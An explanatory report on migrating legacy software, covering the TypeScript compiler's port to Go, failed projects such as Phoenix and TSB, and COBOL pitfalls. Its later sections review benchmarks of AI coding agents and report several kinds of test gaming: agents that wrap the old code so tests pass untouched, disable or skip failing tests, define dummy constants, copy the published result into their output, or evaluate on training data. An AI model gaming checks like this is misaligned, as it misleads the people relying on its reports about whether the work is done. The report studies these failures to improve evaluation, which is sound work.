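Wanting to keep the old compiler's structure also led the team to choose Go. The old compiler relied on garbage collection, the automatic release of unused memory, and had many data structures that refer back to themselves. Go supports both. The team tried Rust, another fast language, but its memory rules make circular structures difficult. Hejlsberg says in Microsoft's *Watch TypeScript creator Anders Hejlsberg on The Peterman Pod* that Rust "just wasn't feasible".

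The programmers wrote the first parts by hand to check that the speed gain was real. They then built a tool that translated TypeScript syntax into Go syntax. Its output contained no syntax errors but did not compile properly, and the team had to redo all the data structures. AI helped only occasionally, because the work began when language models were much weaker. Hejlsberg doubts that a model could have translated the whole compiler without someone checking every line, unless the tests had covered everything.

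Microsoft's *Progress on TypeScript 7* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the TypeScript team had about 20,000 test cases for the compiler. About 6,000 of them produced at least one error in the old compiler, and the new compiler also reported an error in all but 74 of those. The team traced the 74 to unfinished work or intended changes.

The old and new compilers agreed in almost 99% of the cases, but by a loose standard, since they counted as agreeing even when they reported different errors in the same program. The figure also leaves out about 14,000 programs in which the old compiler found nothing wrong and the new one might have raised false alarms.

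Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 7.0* (2026) describes how the team supplemented its test suite with a year of trials on code from large companies, including Google, Slack and Bloomberg, and automated runs on public projects from the code-hosting site GitHub. These runs revealed problems that the team's own tests had missed. A compiler is well suited to this kind of check because any existing program can serve as a test and a failed trial does little harm, whereas Canada's payroll office could not test Phoenix as freely on real paydays.

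The team rewrote its support for checking plain JavaScript and much of the code behind editor features such as automatic completion, instead of porting them exactly. These rewrites changed behaviour. Some JavaScript projects get new errors, and the team closed its old bug reports about editor features because it expected that most no longer applied. Behaviour stayed closest to the old compiler's in the parts that kept its structure, which supports the team's argument.

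Some intended changes went into the old compiler first. TypeScript 6.0, the last version on the old code, adopted new default settings and marked outdated features for removal so that users could adapt before they changed compilers. Code that compiles cleanly in 6.0 should compile identically in 7.0 if the user has turned on one setting for the ordering of types and has not silenced the warnings about outdated features. For the same reason, the Canadian government had meant to simplify its pay rules before moving to Dayforce, but the unions have to agree to those changes.

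TypeScript 7.0, released on 8 July 2026, typically makes full builds 8 to 12 times faster. Compiling Microsoft's VS Code editor, for instance, takes 10.6 seconds instead of 125.7. Even this project ran late, since the team had hoped for a feature-complete version by the end of 2025.

The old compiler is also still in use. Version 7.0 lacked an API, the interface through which other programs use the compiler, so tools such as the code checker typescript-eslint still needed 6.0. Microsoft published a package that lets users install both versions side by side. A preview of the new interface arrived in October with the beta of version 7.1 (Rosenwasser, 2026, *Announcing TypeScript 7.1 Beta*). The release candidate, normally the last step before a final release, followed on 4 December (Rosenwasser, 2026, *Announcing TypeScript 7.1 RC*). The new interface differs from the old one, so toolmakers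 will have to change their code before they can stop using 6.0.

### Sorting the causes

The sample is skewed towards failures because organisations hold inquiries after disasters. TSB's review reportedly cost £25 million, and no bank would spend that to explain a migration its customers never noticed. Many successful projects may also have cancelled a pilot or cut functions to save money, and without knowing how many, we can't tell how much these choices raise the risk. Including one success doesn't correct the skew, particularly when the evidence for it comes from the company that sells the product.

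The investigators' mandates also matter, because investigators asked to examine management will mostly find faults of management. Canada's auditors set out to examine how the department had managed the Phoenix project, and the British regulators judged TSB against rules on how a bank must run its affairs. A programmer who had spent the same months reading Phoenix's code might have listed different faults.

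The table labels a cause of failure technical if the software, data or tests were inadequate, informational if people lacked knowledge they needed, and organisational if the fault lay in decisions about money, time or responsibility. Many causes could fit more than one label. Phoenix's missing functions, for example, were a technical defect at launch that resulted from a budget decision four years earlier.

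| Case | Cause | Kind | Named by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSB | Platform not ready for all customers | Technical | Slaughter and May, in Credit Strategy |
| TSB | No separate environment for performance tests | Technical | Slaughter and May, in Tech Monitor |
| TSB | Board unaware that tests covered one data centre | Informational | Board member, in Scottish Financial Review |
| TSB | Sabis not assessed like an outside supplier | Organisational | Slaughter and May, in Computer Weekly |
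| TSB | Poor control of the programme and its suppliers | Organisational | Financial Conduct Authority, in Mortgage Solutions |
| Phoenix | Failed functions not retested, no test of the whole system | Technical | Office of the Auditor General of Canada |
| Phoenix | Errors in data from the old system | Technical | Departments, in the 2018 audit |
| Phoenix | Departments not properly consulted on what they needed | Informational | Office of the Auditor General of Canada |
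| Phoenix | Deputy minister informed only by project executives | Informational | Office of the Auditor General of Canada |
| Phoenix | Functions cut to fit the budget | Organisational | Office of the Auditor General of Canada |
| Phoenix | No independent oversight of the launch decision | Organisational | Office of the Auditor General of Canada |
| Phoenix | Pay rules not simplified first | Organisational | Goss Gilroy, in the 2026 audit |
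| Netscape | Bug fixes recorded only in the discarded code | Informational | Spolsky, as summarised by Landley |
| Netscape | Almost three years without a major release | Organisational | Spolsky |

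## Where does the hidden difficulty lie?

Code size is a poor guide to how hard a migration will be. In a doctoral thesis from Vienna, *The Art of (Large) System Migration in Early 21st Century IT*, Strobl (2019) followed four organisations replacing old systems. The smallest system, an airport's flight database, had about 250,000 lines of COBOL, while the others had 2 million to 5 million lines. The airport had already failed three times to replace it.

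Strobl chose the four cases from 11 candidates and studied each for several years. He worked on at least one of the projects himself, so his explanations of what succeeded are partly an insider's view. The Utrecht study by Batlajery and colleagues covers more organisations in less depth. The researchers held 23 interviews with the 26 practitioners, sorted the transcripts by topic, and then ran an online survey. 176 of the 198 survey respondents had experience with legacy systems. All the respondents were answering notices on mailing lists and social media, so they may not be typical.

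Most of the difficulties in these studies come from missing information. Engineers can recover some of it from the code, including its build settings and job schedules. They can learn more by running the old system and examining its outputs, logs and stored data. They can get the rest only from people.

### Rules that exist only in the code

Once a program has applied a rule for decades, the staff no longer need to know it. A management consultant with 43 years of experience told Batlajery and colleagues, "People don't know the rules anymore because they never use them." In the survey, half the respondents rated extracting business rules as challenging or very challenging.

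A programmer can usually work out what a rule does by reading the code carefully. The water company's billing program, for example, rounds each charge down. It is harder to tell whether a rule still matters. The airport team checked three months of usage logs for sections of code that never ran. Three months is too short to catch a job that runs once a year, so Strobl recommends collecting logs until the old system is switched off. He also suggests looking for a person or department that wants each old feature, because a feature nobody wants may not be worth moving.

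Automatic translation can carry the rules into new code without anyone understanding them. In one of the airport's failed attempts, a tool converted COBOL to Java and tripled the amount of code. All 104 resulting packages compiled, but the developers tested the functions of only four, and as far as Strobl knows, none of the code ever ran in production. In a quick trial at a government ministry, translating one program produced ten times as much code as the original, with some lines over 7,000 characters long.

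At an Austrian social security agency, a converted benefits calculator went live and cut hardware costs. But only the developers of the old system could understand the new one, and nobody dared make major changes to it. The conversion tools predate coding agents, which may write more readable code. Still, the agency's experience shows that a correct port can leave an organisation as dependent on a few experts as before.

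### Users who depend on accidents

Hyrum's law led Microsoft's TypeScript team to expect that somebody depended on every detail of its compiler. Nordic APIs' *What Does Hyrum’s Law Mean for API Design?* attributes the law to the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, who stated it for the interfaces between programs. It holds regardless of what an interface's documentation promises. The programmer Michael Feathers applies the idea to systems of all kinds in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*. He points out that developers soon hear about a broken behaviour because users complain, and that users can force them to keep behaviour they would rather drop.

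Suppose the water company's program prints bills in order of account number because the old file stores accounts that way. The numbers happen to be grouped by city district, and the printing firm has always bundled the bills for delivery by splitting the stack at certain numbers. A new database returns the accounts in a different order, so bills go to the wrong districts even though each one is correct.

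Speed is also observable behaviour. The airport's staff were used to terminals that responded almost instantly and that they could operate entirely from the keyboard. Strobl describes reproducing this in a web application as one of the project's main challenges, and the team kept most of the new screens as close to the old ones as possible.

Running the old system can show engineers an accidental behaviour, such as the order in which it outputs bills, but not who relies on it. Someone has to ask the firm that prints the bills, and even its staff may not realise they depend on the order until it changes.

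Hyrum's law is a rule of thumb from experience and gives no estimate of how many accidental behaviours matter. It applies most strongly to software such as a compiler, whose developers don't know most of its users. A billing program may send its output to only a handful of recipients, and the company can ask each of them what they rely on.

### Arithmetic, sorting, dates and errors

The same calculation can give different results in two languages. Take a payroll program that deducts 7.65% from gross pay of 1,234.50:

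1,234.50 × 0.0765 = 94.43925

A COBOL programmer declares how many decimal places each field has. If the deduction field has two, COBOL drops the remaining digits and stores 94.43. The manuals *The ROUNDED Phrase* (Micro Focus) and *ROUNDED phrase* (Fujitsu) describe this default. To get ordinary rounding, the programmer has to add the word ROUNDED, which raises the last kept digit by one if the first dropped digit is five or more. If someone translates the program into Java and assumes ordinary rounding, the Java version will deduct 94.44.

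An employer that pays 100,000 staff 26 times a year issues 2.6 million payslips, so a one-cent error on each would total 26,000 a year. If pay varies, the total would probably be nearer 13,000, because truncating and rounding give the same result whenever the dropped part is less than half a cent. The sum is small for such an employer, but about 1.3 million payslips would be wrong.

In this example, anyone who knows COBOL's default can see from the code what will happen. Other results depend on settings outside the program. For numbers stored in binary, IBM provides a compiler option called TRUNC. If a field has six declared digits and the program stores 1,234,567 in it, one setting keeps 234,567 and another keeps the whole number. With a third setting, the compiler assumes that no number is too long, and IBM warns of unpredictable results if one is.

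Even a new version of the same compiler can change a program's results. IBM found that versions 5 and 6 of its COBOL compiler sometimes gave different answers from version 4.2, partly because they rounded certain intermediate values to 33 decimal places instead of 31.

Programs also handle errors differently. Suppose a field can hold at most 9,999.99 and a bill comes to 12,345.67. IBM's *Ensuring Accuracy* describes an option for whether the program drops the leading digit, which would leave 2,345.67, or stops with an error. With the size check described in HP's COBOL manual, the program keeps the field's old value and runs a different set of instructions. A Java program that uses a decimal type without a fixed length would store 12,345.67. That amount is correct, but if the old program used the size check to send large bills to a clerk for review, that review no longer happens.

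Sort order depends on how a computer encodes text. IBM mainframes generally use an encoding called EBCDIC, which places letters before digits, while most newer systems place digits first. Account A17 therefore comes before account 117 on the mainframe and after it on the new system. Many old programs match two sorted files by reading them side by side, and they will miss matches if the files are sorted differently.

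Dates cause trouble when the new system is stricter than the old one. The airport's old system stored a date as eight characters and a time as four, while the new one used a date and time type. Eight characters can hold 31 February, which a date type normally rejects. On the night the clocks go back, 02:30 happens twice, and four characters cannot show which 02:30 is meant.

Engineers can find nearly all of these differences without asking anyone. The code, build settings and language manuals explain most of them, and differential testing can reveal the rest if the test inputs include the edge cases. When nobody knows which settings produced the version in use, running the old system is safer than relying on the code and manuals.

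However, exact imitation makes the new code harder to maintain. The social security agency's converted calculator needed a special library, with its own text types and equality check, to behave like COBOL.

### Dirty historical data

About 60% of respondents to the survey by Batlajery and colleagues rated data migration as challenging or very challenging. One consultant they interviewed had seen important data missing from perhaps 5% of records. The consultant also described insurers formed by repeated mergers of as many as 40 small companies, each with its own data.

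Bad data can survive an earlier migration. In one of Strobl's cases, a university moved its student and staff records from files into a relational database in the mid-1980s. Such a database can enforce rules, for example that every exam result belongs to an existing student. But the quality of the old records was too poor for the university to turn these rules on easily. It planned a clean-up project but never carried it out. When it decided in 2007 to replace the whole system, the database still had no such rules.

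A software architect in the Utrecht interviews said that engineers must then choose between moving the data with all its faults and improving it, which may become a large project of its own. Strobl recommends cleaning the data in the old system before the move. If faulty records reach the new system, its developers have to relax its checks so that users can still edit those records, which also lets users enter new faulty ones.

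Bad data is fairly easy to find, because a search of the stored records will reveal empty fields and impossible dates. The old code may also show what a strange value means. If the billing program uses 99/99/99 to mark an open account, engineers can convert it safely. But if nobody entered a meter reading in 1994, neither the code nor the database contains it. Someone may have it on paper, or it may be lost.

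### Undocumented interfaces and batch schedules

A manager who had helped replace a bank's system told Batlajery and colleagues that the technical difficulty lay in everything around that system, including separate systems for printing, reporting and receiving messages. A different interviewee had found applications that read another application's database directly instead of using its normal interface. An engineer who studies only the application that owns the database will not discover that other applications read it.

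At the airport, 26 other systems depended on the flight database. The team planned a series of releases and then tried to prototype one feature, which recorded when a departing aircraft left its parking position. The feature also calculated delays, sent messages outside the airport, updated gate and parking records, and alerted staff. The prototype failed, as the team had expected, and they had to rethink the whole migration plan because they had underestimated how closely the features were connected.

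Many old systems also do much of their work in batch jobs, which run at set times without a user. Most of the rules in the university's original system were in its nightly batch jobs, so an engineer who tried only the screens would have missed them. The airport ran one job every minute and another every five minutes, and each did many different tasks. When a job began to take longer than its interval, engineers moved some of its tasks to a longer interval, so the information from those tasks arrived later. The schedule therefore reflected years of these adjustments as well as the airport's needs.

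Engineers can read the schedule from configuration files and record which files and messages enter and leave the system. They may have to wait months to record rare events such as a year-end job. They usually can't see what the recipients do with the data. Engineers can tell from a log that the water company's program writes a file for the bank every night, but someone at the bank has to explain what happens if the file arrives an hour late.

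### An old system that keeps changing

An organisation can rarely leave its old system unchanged during a migration. Two managers at a Dutch software house told Batlajery and colleagues that pension law was changing continuously. They described a modernisation that was meant to take three years, but which the company stopped after five and started again. The software architect quoted above warned that a long project delivers what was specified a year and a half earlier.

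Freezing the old system would give the engineers a fixed target, but a pension fund has to apply new laws when they take effect. A freeze also delays other improvements. Strobl expected that an automatic conversion of the ministry's 5 million lines would leave a large backlog of postponed changes, even if the conversion worked.

The data also keeps changing while both systems are in use. At the social security agency, three systems had to share basic customer records for a time, and staff could still edit those records in two of them. When two edits conflicted, someone had to merge them by hand. A team of engineers spent more than a year fixing errors, until the agency allowed changes only in the new system. Strobl concludes that a project must always define which system holds the authoritative version of each piece of data. At the airport, that was the old system until a planned switch,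 and the new one afterward.

Engineers can find changes already made to the old system by reading its current code, and can repeatedly compare the two systems to see where the new one has fallen behind. They can learn about future changes only from people, such as the officials drafting a pension law, who sometimes don't know yet what will change.

### Which old behaviour should survive

Engineers may know exactly what the old system does and still not know what to build, because people disagree about which behaviour to keep. In *The Legacy Problem in Government Agencies*, Alexandrova, Rapanotti and Horrocks (2015) studied this problem in about 30 public bodies in North America and Europe, using an online survey with 36 full responses and interviews with eight practitioners. Almost 43% of respondents said that a lot or almost all of the old system's features carried over into its replacement.

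The most common reason was to avoid changing how the organisation works, which 64% said was always or often a factor. About 58% cited users' habits, and the same share cited laws or policies. The legal constraints were not always fixed, since one agency got the law changed during its project. In another project, an interviewee blamed the supplier, which kept offering to customise its product and ended up reproducing the old process almost exactly.

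Alexandrova and colleagues argue that agencies copy many features unnecessarily, and that some of these exist only because of the old technology's limits. Their interviews support this, but in their survey they asked only how many features carried over, and those features may well be needed. The survey sample is also small, and the response rate is unknown. Leaving out needed features can be worse than copying unnecessary ones, as when Canada launched its Phoenix pay system without functions that its employees needed.

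Strobl instead advises keeping existing functions exactly as they are unless someone requests and documents a change. The airport followed this rule strictly, because it would have had to close after about four hours without its flight database.

Yet even the airport had to make an exception, for planes that take off and unexpectedly return. The old system recorded the return by adding a landing time to the departure record. This required workarounds in several places and failed in unusual cases, such as when the passengers then left on a different aircraft. The team wanted the new system to create separate records for the return and the second departure, but then the two systems would hold different flights during the parallel run, and the engineers could no longer match them.

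They solved this by changing the old system first. This was by far the largest change to its functions in years, and managers objected strongly to altering software they were about to retire. Strobl considers the change one of the main reasons the project succeeded, and its absence a core reason the earlier attempts had failed. He may be right, but a single case can't show that the earlier teams would have succeeded with the same change.

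The payroll deduction raises the same question. If the tax rules require rounding, the old program has been deducting a cent too little for years whenever it dropped half a cent or more, and the employer has to decide whether the new program should repeat the error. An engineer can use the code and tests to confirm that the old system deducts 94.43, but not to determine whether that is the amount it should deduct.

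### Code, running system or people

Practitioners disagree about which source of requirements is best. In the survey by Alexandrova and colleagues, 81% of respondents rated interviews with the system's users as very useful or the most useful source, and only 19% rated the old code that highly. But most of the respondents' agencies usually replace old systems with commercial products, so they have less need to read old code than a team writing a port. Strobl considers reading the code essential for checking what logs and stored data suggest.

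The airport team combined all three. Besides reading the COBOL, it fed live flight messages to a test version of the new software and compared the resulting data with the old system's. Strobl equates this with running 800 new test cases a day. It was most useful for exposing rare situations, some of which the analysts had never considered. Staff entered fewer than 10% of transactions by hand. To cover those, testers sat beside the staff, typed the same entries into the test system and asked the reason for each one.

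People who know the system can often explain things that are also in the code, and may do so faster than a newcomer can read it. The last column of the table therefore lists only what engineers cannot learn by reading the code or running the system.

| Difficulty | From the code | From running the system | Only from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undocumented rules | What the rule does | Whether it is still used | Why it exists and whether anyone needs it |
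| Accidental behaviour | Sometimes its cause | The behaviour itself | Who depends on it |
| Language differences | Nearly all, with manuals and build settings | Which settings are really in use | Almost nothing |
| Dirty data | How the old program treats odd values | Which records are faulty | The correct values, if anyone has them |
| Interfaces and schedules | Job times and known connections | Files and messages actually sent | What recipients do with them |
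| Changes during the work | Changes already made | Where the new system has fallen behind | Changes still to come |
| Disputed behaviour | What the system does now | How often it happens | Whether it should continue |

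## Can passing tests show that a migration is done?

Running the old and new systems side by side can reveal most differences in how they behave, but it can't show that anyone has replaced the old one. A benchmark for migrations therefore needs separate evidence that the migrated system runs on the new technology. Hong and colleagues collected both kinds of evidence in SWE Refactor Bench and reported in August 2026 that 28 of 520 attempts by AI agents had passed all the checks.

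### Why untouched code gets full marks

Most coding benchmarks start with a bug or missing feature and at least one test that fails because of it. If that test passes afterwards, the agent has changed something. But a port starts with a working program, so tests of its behaviour pass before the agent has done anything.

Hong and colleagues state the problem formally. Let R be the original repository, meaning the folder that holds a project's code and build files. Let T be any set of tests whose expected results come from running R. The share of these tests that R itself passes is

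rate(R; T) = 1

whatever T contains. Adding more tests can't help, because the original passes each new one by construction.

An agent can also appear to have done some work, and pass every test, by writing new code that only calls the old code. If asked to move a C library to Rust, it could keep the C code and write a thin layer of Rust that forwards every call to it. At the water company, a new Java program could run the old COBOL program in the background and print its output. Every bill would be correct, but the company would still need a COBOL programmer.

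Hong and colleagues call this problem "blindness". The agent can exploit it without breaking any rule of the test, so tighter security around the tests would make no difference.

### The tasks, the stages and the score

The 20 tasks in SWE Refactor Bench come from open-source projects. Seven change the programming language, and one of these moves cmark, a text-formatting library, from C to Rust. Seven change the framework, the library around which programmers organise an application. Three change the host platform, and three change the build tools that turn source code into an installable product.

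For each task, the agent gets the original code, the tools for both technologies, written instructions and 6 to 30 hours to work. It can run the original program any number of times but has no internet access. The researchers removed each project's version history in case it described an earlier migration.

Scoring starts with an audit of whether the migration happened. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reads the old and new code and answers five to ten questions about the project, such as whether the build still compiles any C. It answers each question three times, and the majority answer counts. One failed question reduces the whole score to zero.

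The second stage runs fixed tests recorded from the original programs, about 6,500 per task on average. A single failure here also gives the task a score of zero.

In the third stage, six coding agents each spend an hour looking for differences between the old and new versions that the fixed tests missed. Five have an assigned area, and the sixth can look anywhere. To report a difference, a verifying agent must supply a test that passes on the original and fails on the migrated version, and the failure must recur three times.

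The score S is

S = g × b × (0.4 + 0.6 × s/6)

where g is 1 if the attempt passes the audit and 0 otherwise, b is 1 if it passes every fixed test and 0 otherwise, and s is the number of verifying agents that find no difference. Suppose an agent ports the billing program, passes the first two stages, and then two of the six verifying agents each find a bill that comes out differently. With s = 4, the score is 1 × 1 × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.8, which Hong and colleagues would report as 80 out of 100. They accept a migration only if all six verifying agents find nothing.

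### Where the 520 attempts ended

Hong and colleagues tested eight models at various reasoning-effort settings, for a total of 26 configurations. Each configuration attempted every task once.

| Result | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Failed the audit and some fixed tests | 150 |
| Failed the audit but passed every fixed test | 30 |
| Passed the audit but failed some fixed tests | 252 |
| Passed both, but a verifying agent found a difference | 60 |
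| Accepted | 28 |

In the audit, 340 attempts counted as real migrations. Of these, 88 passed every fixed test, but the verifying agents found a difference in 60 of the 88 within an hour, leaving 28. With the fixed tests alone, the researchers would have accepted 118 attempts, including 30 that had failed the audit.

In 252 attempts, the model migrated the program but changed some of its behaviour, while only 30 "blind" attempts avoided the work. Still, the blind attempts make up a quarter of all perfect test results, so a ranking based on tests would have been badly wrong near the top. Three of the eight models had no accepted migrations, yet together they had 22 perfect test results.

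Some of the 30 had done a lot of work. Five were attempts to move cmark from C to Rust. In one, Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, removed all the C, passed all 4,184 fixed tests and met seven of the eight audit criteria. It failed the criterion requiring that Rust really be the implementation, because the new code copied the old data structures field by field and still managed memory by hand. People usually move C code to Rust for protection against memory errors, which this version didn't provide.

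Yet this attempt appears to meet Hong and colleagues' migration condition, since the product is built from Rust and the C is gone. The audit question it failed is about the quality of the new code. Microsoft's TypeScript team deliberately copied the structure of its old compiler, and that still counts as a migration. At least five of the 30 attempts therefore replaced the old language without achieving the purpose of the change.

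The 28 accepted migrations are also less varied than the list of tasks suggests. They come from only seven tasks. Nine are from the smallest, an 803-line program for uploading files, and six are from changing the build tools of PyCryptodome, a Python encryption library.

Mean scores were 31.4 for build tool migrations, 17.2 for platforms, 12.0 for frameworks and 5.6 for languages. Four language migrations passed, but three of those were from JavaScript to its close relative TypeScript. One of the 156 attempts at the other six language tasks was accepted, a port of the go-yaml library from Go to Zig. A move from COBOL to Java is more like these six tasks than like the upload program.

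Claude Opus 5, at its second-highest effort setting, had the highest score, 47.0, but only five of its 20 migrations were accepted. Nearly half of its points came from six others in which verifying agents had found differences.

### The last one per cent

Of the 340 attempts that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed tests and 36% passed at least 99.9%, but only 26% passed all of them.

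The average pass rate barely reflects this last step. Between Claude Opus 5's lowest and second-highest effort settings, its average pass rate on the fixed tests rose only from 92.5% to 92.8%, while its score rose from 20.5 to 47.0. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had the highest average pass rate of any configuration, 93.9%, but scored only 19.5.

Of the 520 attempts, 18 failed exactly one test, and different models often failed the same one. Four models moved a demonstration website from the Vue framework to React and passed 21,768 of 21,769 tests. The original site redirects visitors from its home page to an address ending in "/#/", but the new versions do not. Hong and colleagues say this breaks every bookmark and shared link to the site. Five models changed PyCryptodome's build tools and passed 380 of 381 tests, but they left the package's long description empty, which would have made its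 public download page blank.

Both faults would matter to users, though an engineer who knew about them could probably fix either one quickly. The agents didn't know about them because they never saw the tests. They could have run the original program and compared its results with their own, but in these cases they either didn't make the right comparison or overlooked the result.

The 99% threshold also allows different numbers of failures in different tasks. An agent can fail only one of the 113 fixed tests for GraphHopper, a route planner, and still reach 99%, while on the Vue website it can fail up to 217.

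### What the verifying agents found

When a verifying agent found a difference, it did so in a median of 17 minutes. Two of the examples show why the researchers had not thought to test for such differences.

The first concerns go-yaml, which reads YAML, a text format common in configuration files. A YAML file can contain a time such as 2001-12-14T21:59:43.10Z, where .10 is a fraction of a second. The original library also accepts a comma in place of the decimal point, because it relies on a date function in Go's standard library that allows one. The Zig version returns the entry with a comma as ordinary text, so a program that tries to calculate with it may fail.

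The second example is ChartMuseum, a server that stores software packages. Users can upload a package as a web form or a raw file, and the server chooses between two upload routines by reading the Content-Type header. The original cuts the header off at the first space or semicolon, while the migrated version cuts it only at a semicolon. A request with a space before the semicolon therefore goes to a different routine in each version.

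In both cases the behaviour came from a library the program used. An engineer could read all of go-yaml's own code without learning that commas were allowed in times. Hyrum's law is about accidental behaviour like this, and nobody knows how many people depend on it. Hong and colleagues treat every such difference as proof that the migration is incomplete, but the owner of a real system might decide that no one writes times with commas and leave the difference unfixed.

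For example, the list given to the verifying agents for cmark limited what counted. It named 15 areas to search and 11 to leave alone, and the 11 included behaviour that was already wrong in the original.

### How far to trust the scores

Because a model conducts the audit, Hong and colleagues compared its verdicts with human judgement. Two software engineering researchers, who had not seen those verdicts, assessed all 156 attempts at six of the tasks. They agreed with the model on 140, or 90%; chance would have produced agreement on about half. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.795, where 1 would be perfect.

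The model was stricter than the researcher in 14 of the 16 disagreements. Twelve of those 14 attempts also failed fixed tests, so they would have scored zero anyway. The other two passed every fixed test and scored zero only because of the audit. The sample contained 15 such "blind" attempts, and the researchers would have counted two of them as real migrations. Each researcher assessed different tasks, so nobody measured how often two people would agree.

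The third stage depends heavily on which models search for differences. Two of the six verifying agents ran on Claude Opus 5, and they found differences in 56% and 53% of the 88 attempts they examined. The other four found differences in only 22% to 26%. Without the two strongest agents, the researchers would have accepted 46 migrations instead of 28. Acceptance therefore means that these agents found no differences in an hour, and stronger agents would probably find more.

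Claude Opus 5 was also the highest-scoring contestant, so it checked some of its own work. Its two verifying agents found differences less often in migrations written by Opus (41%) than in the rest (65%). Better migrations are a more likely explanation than bias, because the other four agents showed a similar pattern (17% against 29%).

A more serious weakness is that each configuration attempted each task only once. Treating the 20 results behind the top score as independent draws gives a standard error of about 10 points. Claude Opus 5 scored 34.5 one effort setting below its best and 31.0 one setting above it. Differences of this size could easily be luck, and so could any apparent benefit or harm from more effort. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete*, which covers other kinds of coding task, reports that models were two to three times as likely to succeed at least once in three tries as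 to succeed all three times.

Finally, the programs are small compared with legacy systems. Half have fewer than about 14,000 lines. The largest, the SQLite database, has 358,006 lines but only had to move to a new host platform. The largest program that had to change language has just under 40,000 lines, while the airport system that three attempts failed to migrate had about 250,000. The benchmark programs are also public, so models may have seen them in training, and they all build and run cleanly before the agent starts. A poor result is therefore fairly strong evidence that the same agents would struggle with a bank's core system, but a good result is much weaker evidence that they could migrate one.

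### Is it fair to give zero for one mistake?

Hong and colleagues defend their rule on the grounds that other programs use the migrated one. A library that gives a wrong answer once in a thousand calls can't replace the old one, because some program makes that call. The argument is persuasive for zlib, a compression library in their set that much other software relies on.

The scoring rule in SWE Refactor Bench is less persuasive as a description of how migrations work. A human team runs its tests and fixes the failures before cutover. Microsoft's new TypeScript compiler deliberately differs from the old one in several places, so it would score zero under this rule.

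The formula is also inconsistent. An attempt that fails one of the 21,769 fixed tests gets no points, but an attempt still gets 40 points if all six verifying agents find a difference. The penalty depends on whether the researchers or the verifying agents thought of the test.

The rule makes sense for testing whether an agent can deliver a finished replacement with no human help. A company that plans to have engineers check and finish the work would find it more useful to know how much is left to do, which a score of zero doesn't measure.

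*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) uses another scoring method for 100 change requests that working engineers wrote for large open-source projects. An agent earns partial credit for each requirement it meets, but some requirements are compulsory, to reflect what a maintainer would reject. Before release, Pigott checked that the untouched repository scores 0 on every task and the reference solution scores 1. These scores are easier to arrange for a change request than for a port, because the old code lacks the requested change.

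The ExpertCrowd-SWE results also cover newer models than those Hong and colleagues tested in August. Claude Opus 5.5 earned 67.3% of the available credit and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but on 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. In SWE-CoWork, another November benchmark, agents work in a simulated software company. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same two models passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments. Some of those failures probably occurred because the requirements were scattered among simulated colleagues and sometimes conflicted. Neither benchmark tests migration, but both suggest that newer models, like those tested in August, often get most of a task right without completing it.

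### Upgrades that start with failing tests

Untouched code can't pass the tests if it doesn't work in the new environment. *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) collects 228 open-source Java projects that build under Java 8 but fail under Java 17. An agent has to change something to get a working build, but it can change the wrong thing, for instance by deleting the failing tests or the code they test.

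Some of the agents stopped tests from running. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash edited one project's build settings so that two failing tests no longer ran. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrote a test to skip itself on newer versions of Java. Both builds then passed.

May and colleagues therefore added a rule about coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run. A migrated project must compile, pass all its original tests, and have coverage no more than five percentage points below the original. They chose the limit after examining 50 attempts by hand. Legitimate changes lowered coverage by less than 2.5 points, while every drop of more than five points came from cheating. Many cheating attempts lowered coverage by less than five points, so the rule catches only the more obvious ones.

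A coverage requirement can also miss deleted code, because coverage is a ratio. Suppose a program has 1,000 lines and its tests run 800 of them, for 80% coverage. If an agent deletes a 200-line module, 160 lines of which were covered, along with the module's tests, the remaining tests run 640 of 800 lines, and coverage is still 80%. Only the requirement that every original test pass could catch this, and only if the evaluators check that all those tests ran.

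The scores are now mainly of historical interest. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 63.2% of projects passing their tests and 52.3% also meeting the coverage rule. About one in six of the projects that passed their tests failed the coverage rule. Each model was run only once, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Stopping agents from changing the tests doesn't solve the problem if the tests are weak. *TimeMachine-bench* (Fujii, Morishita and colleagues, 2026) used 100 Python projects whose tests began to fail when the libraries the projects depend on changed. The agents could not edit the tests. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, got all the tests to pass in 99 of the 100 projects.

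At least one of those successes was spurious. A library for managing network devices had moved some constants (named fixed values) to a different file. The model looked for them in several places, didn't find them, and defined dummy constants with the same names. The tests passed because none of them depended on the real values. Code that does depend on those values could now go wrong without warning.

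Fujii and colleagues also compared the agents' edits with the smallest fix that a human programmer had found. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 78% on this measure, which they take to mean that over a fifth of its edits were unnecessary, but a different and equally good fix could also lower the score. The human's fixes changed a median of two lines, and 64 of the 100 projects took less than 15 minutes to fix, so a 99% pass rate on them is weak evidence about a migration that takes months.

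### New hardware and translated tests

In *XStack*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) changed the hardware as well as the software. Agents had to move 20 machine-learning projects from PyTorch, a library used mostly on Nvidia's chips, to JAX, which runs on Google's. The original code does not support the new chips, so an agent can't submit it unchanged. The researchers ran the new code on a clean machine and checked whether it reproduced the original project's published result, such as a model's accuracy. The agents did not know which result would be checked or what value they had to reach.

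Across seven agents, 102 results reached the required value, but two judges, both running on GPT-5.6 Sol, rejected 56 of them. Of these, 21 broke a rule specific to the benchmark. After a failed first attempt, an agent could try again but change only the script that starts the program, and these agents had rebuilt other parts of the code inside that script. The other 35 rejections made up about a third of the 102 results. One agent had written the published number into its results file beside its own. Another had tested its model on the same data it had used for training, which makes almost any model look good.

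Cai and colleagues checked many of the rejections by hand and agreed with them but, unlike Hong and colleagues, they don't give a rate of agreement. Claude Opus 5 reached the required value on 95% of the projects, but only 75% passed every check.

When a migration changes the programming language, someone usually has to translate the project's tests too, because they are written in the old language. If an agent does this, passing the translated tests may prove less than passing the originals. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, asked three agents to translate the tests for 50 C++ projects of up to about 10,000 lines that already had Rust versions.

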